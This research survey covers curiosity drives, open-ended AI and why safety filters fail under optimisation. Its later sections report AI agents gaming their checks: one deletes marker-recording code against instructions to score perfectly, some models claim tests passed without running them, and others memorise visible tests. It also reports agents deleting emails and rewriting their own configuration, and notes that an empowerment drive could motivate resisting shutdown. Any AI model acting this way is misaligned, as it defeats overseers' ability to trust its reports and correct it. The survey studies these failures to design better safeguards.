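Suppose a robot finds someone in a burning house. It gives a value of 100 to saving them, and would learn 30 units of information by standing back to see how people behave in a fire. If each unit of information adds 1 to its total, it goes in. If each adds 5, watching is worth 150 and the robot stays outside. A robot that cared only about saving people would be interested in the fire too, but only in facts that might help with a rescue. (Even that robot might stand and watch, if it expected the lesson to save two people later. Removing the drive removes one source of conflict,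 not every reason to treat people as data.)

One objection to building AI without curiosity is that a robot would be worse at rescues, since it might never notice the fire hose in the corner. The usual answer, drawn from chess, is that a robot can search its surroundings because that helps it reach its goal, even if it isn't curious. Losing the queen is generally disastrous, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to protect its queen because doing so helped it win, without needing a special desire to keep it. Similarly, a person who badly wants to achieve something will read an extremely boring book if it contains the necessary facts, even though their curiosity makes them want to stop.

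Designers could compromise by using a curiosity drive early in training and switching it off once the agent understands why information is useful. They would need some way to tell that the drive was really gone and that training hadn't led the agent to want information for its own sake.

A comment on Soares's essay argues that even the early stage may not require a drive. The commenter thinks that curiosity and play suit animals because each animal has to learn nearly everything afresh in one short life. A kitten must practise pouncing because nobody can copy a grown cat's brain into its head, whereas a robot cat could start with the skills of every robot cat before it. If a fleet of robots shared what its members learned, each robot could even, unlike a curious animal, stick fanatically to one theory of the world until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the fleet would learn from the result.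 Machines can also learn from the enormous amount of video in which people try foolish things.

Another commenter on the same essay expects powerful minds to have curiosity drives unless developers work hard to prevent it, because such drives let an agent improve its models and abilities through free play. The disagreement is partly about which training methods will matter. An agent that has to discover everything by trial and error has more use for a curiosity drive than one that starts out trained on most of what humans have written.

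### Evidence from existing agents

Experiments are most informative about whether a curiosity drive is needed. Burda and colleagues' novelty bonus more than tripled the score on Montezuma's Revenge, which supports the people who expect designers to keep using such bonuses. But Go-Explore scored several times higher still with no novelty bonus in its reward, by keeping an archive of places and returning to them. The game required thorough exploration, which designers could supply with a rule outside the agent's reward. This favours Soares only in part, because people wrote the rule and the agent didn't work out for itself that exploring would be useful.

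Language models acquired most of their abilities by predicting text, with no term for curiosity in their training objective, so a machine can evidently become very capable without one. But capable models have not always judged well what to find out. GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, was worse than a simple rule at searching for the peak of a hidden curve, though later models may well do better. Adding a novelty bonus to training on mathematics problems has raised accuracy by a few percentage points, which gives developers a reason to use one even though it is far from necessary.

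Some evidence also supports a temporary curiosity drive. In some but not all of the games Agent57 played, its curious policies did best only early in training.

None of these experiments tested whether a bonus used in training creates a lasting desire for novelty. Researchers could train two agents to the same level of skill, one with a bonus and one without, remove the bonus, and offer both a choice between finishing a task and looking at something new. If the agent trained with the bonus kept leaving the task to look at new things, this would count against the idea that designers can switch curiosity off by removing the bonus. It would also be mildly encouraging for Musk, whose plan depends on curiosity lasting.

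Existing agents give reason to doubt that people would remain the most interesting option, though they don't settle the question. They have repeatedly found easier sources of novelty than the ones their designers had in mind, such as firing a weapon over and over or driving in and out of a maze. A superintelligence might have a far richer idea of what is interesting. But the remedies for those failures create another problem for Musk's argument. An agent escapes the noisy television if its bonus fades once there is nothing more to learn, and a bonus that fades would also let an AI lose interest in people. A bonus that never faded might hold its attention on humanity indefinitely, but it might instead hold it on the television's static.

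These experiments mostly can't show whether an AI that is curious about people would treat them well, because hardly any of the experiments include anyone to treat well or badly. The closest case may be the robot arm that Pathak and colleagues rewarded for disagreement among its models' predictions. It sought out unfamiliar objects, and its reward didn't depend on whether it damaged them.

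## How filters fail when combined or optimised against

A designer who doesn't trust curiosity alone to keep an agent safe can make the agent's filter stricter or add a second one. A stricter filter also rejects more novelty worth pursuing, and a second filter helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Either filter may stop working once training rewards the agent for getting past it.

### How strict to be

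Suppose a filter gives each new option a danger score and rejects any that score above a cutoff. Worthwhile options score 4 on average and harmful ones score 6. Scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap.

| Cutoff | Worthwhile options rejected | Harmful options admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 6 | 2% | 50% |

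Moving the cutoff to admit fewer harmful options also rejects more worthwhile ones, and vice versa. ActSafe, for example, stayed within its safety limit but lost some reward. A more accurate score can reduce both errors. If harmful options scored 7 on average, a cutoff of 5 would still reject 16% of worthwhile options but admit only 2% of harmful ones.

Open-ended systems keep producing things nobody has seen before. Researchers disagree about how accurately anyone could score the danger of such things, and about how much would be lost in the meantime under a strict cutoff.

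Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that creativity and control are in tension. In most machine learning, designers optimise directly for the result they want. In an open-ended search, they set up conditions that they hope will lead to it, much as regulators do with an economy. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think that nearly everything of moral worth came from people pursuing ends other than reproduction. A filter that kept agents to their original objective would have ruled all of that out.

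One paper compares a society where scientists study whatever they like and share everything with one where a central agency decides what they study and restricts what they share. The first might publish a better way to make biological weapons, while the second would probably make little progress. Evidence from nature is mixed on whether people can steer such processes. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest devastated other wildlife and left the pest alone. The paper draws no firm conclusion about whether the tension between freedom and control can be resolved.

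### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

The case for accepting the risk is that there may be no other way to build the most capable systems. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI that outperforms everyone must be able to find solutions nobody has found. They doubt that training on a fixed set of human data could teach this, because discovery means continually adapting to what one has already produced.

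They call a system open-ended, from the point of view of a particular observer, if its products are both novel and learnable. Let loss(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. Then:

novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with loss(t, T′) > loss(t, T)

learnable: for every t < t′ < T, loss(t′, T) < loss(t, T)

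A series is open-ended for an observer if there is always something harder to predict further ahead, and seeing more of the past always helps the observer predict it. Television static fails the first condition once the observer has learned the probabilities behind it. A television that switched to a new, unrelated pattern of randomness on every channel would fail the second, because watching the old channels wouldn't help the observer predict the next one. A series of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for a superintelligent alien, who would find nothing new in them.

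Hughes and colleagues treat people as the observers who matter most for safety. If people can no longer follow what a system produces, it is no longer open-ended for them, so keeping it understandable is part of the goal. But their definition of open-endedness doesn't mention harm. A clear recipe for a dangerous virus could be both novel and learnable. They acknowledge such dangers and say nobody should be trying to build a powerful open-ended system that poses them. They also say nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

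Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, reply that the novelty condition is the problem. If a system will always go on to produce something less predictable, a safety check it passes today may not hold for what it produces next year. They estimate a product's risk as its expected harm given what the observer knows so far, and call the product acceptably safe if that risk is below a threshold. A later product can exceed the threshold even if every earlier one was below it.

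They also say that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. For high-stakes uses, they suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour known to be safe, limiting how much each product may differ from the last, and monitoring the system for as long as it runs.

Whether an unpredictable system is dangerous also depends on what it can affect. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that experts found surprising and could learn from. Nobody could predict which moves it would choose, but it could only make moves on a Go board.

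The triangle is also asserted rather than measured. It describes what happens when a designer moves a fixed filter's cutoff, but a better filter could make a system safer without making it slower or less original. Sheth and colleagues cite the example of OpenClaw, an autonomous software agent that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its library of add-on skills. This example shows that safety work fell behind, but it doesn't show that this was unavoidable.

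Researchers disagree about whether open-endedness makes AI more dangerous. Cong Lu, a computer scientist who builds such systems, told Science News that it is "one of the most dangerous areas of machine learning", because nothing guarantees that the system will focus only on safe ideas. Jakob Foerster thought it could increase safety by creating systems with different interests, which would keep a balance of power. Sheth and colleagues answer a similar argument by pointing out that cooperation in a controlled setting may break down in a long, loosely constrained run, and that groups can amplify failures as well as correct them.

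### Keeping only the best

A strict filter can discard versions that would have led to better ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent that modifies itself. The system archives every version that can still edit code, including those that do worse than their parents, and any archived version may become the parent of the next. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of programming tasks, up from 20%. Performance dropped twice in its ancestry, so a rule that discarded every version worse than its parent would have prevented that agent from being produced through this lineage.

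Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used a much stricter rule. Their system, AIDE², always edits the best agent found so far and keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher. In eight days it made 99 proposals and accepted seven. On four benchmarks that played no part in the selection, the final agent matched or beat one that engineers had developed over two years. The strict filter therefore didn't prevent useful discoveries, though a lucky score could have put a worse agent in first place and misdirected the rewrites that followed.

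These results don't show which rule is better, because the two systems used different models and tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine outperformed a version of itself with no archive, but that comparison didn't test keeping only the best agent, because the version without an archive built on its most recent working agent, even if it was a poor one.

A benchmark that Ecoffet and colleagues call selective discovery would test the trade-off more directly. The search gets one list of categories in which it should find excellent solutions and another in which it must never find any. In a simpler version, a robot has to find as many different behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Researchers could run the same search at several levels of strictness and count the wanted and forbidden discoveries at each. The runs would need to be long, because rejecting a dull-looking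 option may do no harm until much later, when the search could have built on it. If strict settings lost few good discoveries even in long runs, the triangle would be much less of a constraint than Sheth and colleagues believe.

The same paper proposes stopping a search partway and continuing it from that point several times with different random choices. If some continuations turned out harmless and others harmful, a safety check at the point where they split would be little help in predicting what came next.

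### Adding a second filter

Suppose two filters each admit 10% of harmful options. If their errors are independent, the second filter stops nine tenths of what got past the first, so together they admit 1%, or 10 harmful options out of 1,000. If both rely on the same language model, they may misjudge exactly the same options. The second filter then adds nothing, and 100 get through. For the cases in between:

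share that both admit = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of harmful options that each filter admits, and r is the correlation between the two filters' errors on those options. With p at 10%, the share of harmful options that pass both filters is 1% if the errors are independent, 2.8% if r is 0.2, and 5.5% if r is 0.5.

Two independent filters stop more harmful options than two identical ones, but they also reject more worthwhile ones. If each filter wrongly rejects 10% of worthwhile options, two independent filters reject 19% of them, while two identical ones reject 10%.

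Filters in real systems often share a source of error. Faldor and colleagues' OMNI-EPIC uses language models both to propose tasks and to check whether they are interesting, so a mistaken idea of what is interesting could get past both steps. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate both novelty and risk where formal rules won't work. If one model did both jobs, an option it misunderstood could look both original and harmless.

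### Information gain and control

Filters are more likely to make different mistakes if they measure different things. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, combined information gain with empowerment, which is how much influence an agent has over what happens next:

empowerment = the most information that the agent's choice of action can carry about the next state

The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. On ordinary floor, each action reliably leads to a different state, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. On ice so slippery that the agent's action doesn't affect where it ends up, empowerment is zero.

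The agent started in a corner of a grid world and had to leave through a gap between walls and lava. Touching the lava ended the episode. After the gap, the agent could reach a larger area by a short route over ice or a longer one over solid floor. Each version ran five times, for 10,000 steps each time, with no reward from the task.

The agent rewarded only for information gain discovered the most states, but it kept trying to predict the ice and often slid into lava. The agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed at its starting position and so never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death.

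The combination works because rewarding information alone draws the agent too strongly to randomness, while rewarding control alone makes it too reluctant to move. But adding the two terms isn't quite the same as applying two filters, since a large enough value of one can outweigh a complete lack of the other. If stepping onto ice offered 3 bits of information and no control, and stepping onto the floor offered 1 bit of information and 1.6 bits of control, the agent would choose the ice, by 3 to 2.6. Multiplying the terms, which the researchers also tried, would give the ice a value of zero.

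States per death is also a lenient measure. An agent that finds 200 states and dies ten times scores the same as one that finds 20 and dies once. That is reasonable in a game that restarts, but a real robot's exploration would end at the first death.

The benefit was smaller for a second agent, which had to learn its own model of the world from images. Mantiuk and colleagues also trained this agent without task rewards in four kinds of grid world, then gave it a task in a new layout. Information gain helped more in predictable worlds, and empowerment helped more in random ones. The combinations generally did at least as well as either reward alone.

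Even these two rewards aren't fully independent, because the agent calculates both from the same model of the world. Until it has tried a square, it can't use either reward to determine whether the square is floor or lava. A drive for control could also be dangerous in a more capable agent, because switching the agent off would reduce its empowerment to zero, which would give it a reason to resist.

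Researchers could measure how often two filters make the same errors by collecting 1,000 options known to be harmful and counting how many get past both. If each filter admits 10% of the options, about 10 would get past both if the errors were independent, and about 55 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Researchers could compare pairs that share a language model, pairs that use different models, and pairs that rely on different kinds of evidence. The options would have to be unlike anything in the models' training data, because two filters may make different mistakes about familiar things but the same mistake about unfamiliar ones. Similarly, several neural networks can agree because none of them has relevant data.

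### When the agent learns to pass

These calculations assume that harmful options reach the filter by chance, but optimisation makes it more likely that one gets through. If a filter wrongly admits one in every 1,000 harmful options, a search that tries 5,000 of them has a 99% chance of getting at least one through. The search will then build on that option if it scores well.

This happened when Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in a language model. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and that they had all passed, when it hadn't run anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code record special markers whenever it really used a tool. A separate check searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool's output.

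One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had deleted the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The check therefore found nothing, even though the fault remained. The researchers would have picked the wrong agent if they had gone by the scores alone. The archive's record of code changes showed the deletion.

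The researchers had hidden the check from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when it wasn't hidden. Hiding the check didn't prevent the gaming, because it depended on markers in code that the agents could edit.

Sheth and colleagues describe two reported incidents with a similar weakness, in which the rules were somewhere the agent could lose or rewrite them, though neither involved gaming a score. In one, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after a routine that shortens its memory discarded an instruction to ask first. In the other, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

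Gaming is also common in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly modify programs and a scoring function selects the best. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one user found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its "length". Before each run, a second AI agent checked the scoring function for weaknesses the developers had seen before. The agent was good at finding the common ones, but new ones still often appeared during the runs.

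A single inflated score can do lasting damage in such a system, because high-scoring programs become the parents of later ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes using a separate agent to read each program after scoring and exclude any that seem to exploit the scoring method. This stops a detected trick from spreading, but the agent is a second filter, and it helps less if it tends to miss the same tricks as the first.

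### Whether hidden tests hold up

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between passing a filter and doing the job. It gives coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data reader to a whole operating system. The agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would require both at once.

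Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores were about 21 percentage points for programs whose reference version had under 10,000 lines, and reached 100 points for those above 25,000 lines. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew as the search continued.

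Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it must include some failures from lack of ability. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they found it harder to make the parts of a large program work together. Other cases are hard to explain that way. For example, one agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the visible tests.

AIDE² provides the most encouraging evidence. Its agents saw only a public score while they worked on a task, and the system chose among them using results on hidden data. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on a kind of task not used in the selection, speeding up small programs for graphics chips. They counted an agent as gaming the test when its program looked faster in isolation but wasn't faster in real use. The gaming rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the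 agent built by engineers. With only 38 cases, that is a drop from about 21 to 12, so chance may explain part of it. The researchers also couldn't tell which changes caused the drop.

The final agent also repaired a broken scoring script instead of exploiting it. The script had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The repair would also have protected the agent's own score, so it is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems. It also shows that the agent could change how its work was scored, like the agent that deleted the markers.

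Hidden data may become less useful the more often a system uses it to choose between candidates. AIDE² compared about 100 agents. A search that compared millions would be more likely to find one that happened to suit the hidden data without being better in general.

To find out whether any filter can withstand more optimisation, researchers could run the same self-modifying system several times, giving the filter more protection each time. The agent could see the filter in the first version but not in the second. In a third, the filter could depend on nothing that the agent can edit. A fourth could keep updating the filter as the agent changes, as Sheth and colleagues propose. People would regularly inspect a sample of what the filter had admitted and count its mistakes. If the error rate levelled off and stayed level as the search continued, designers would have some grounds for relying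 on that kind of filter. If it kept rising, they would need to limit the search as well. The experiment should use a filter that judges danger or interest, because nearly all the documented cases involve agents gaming scores for task performance.
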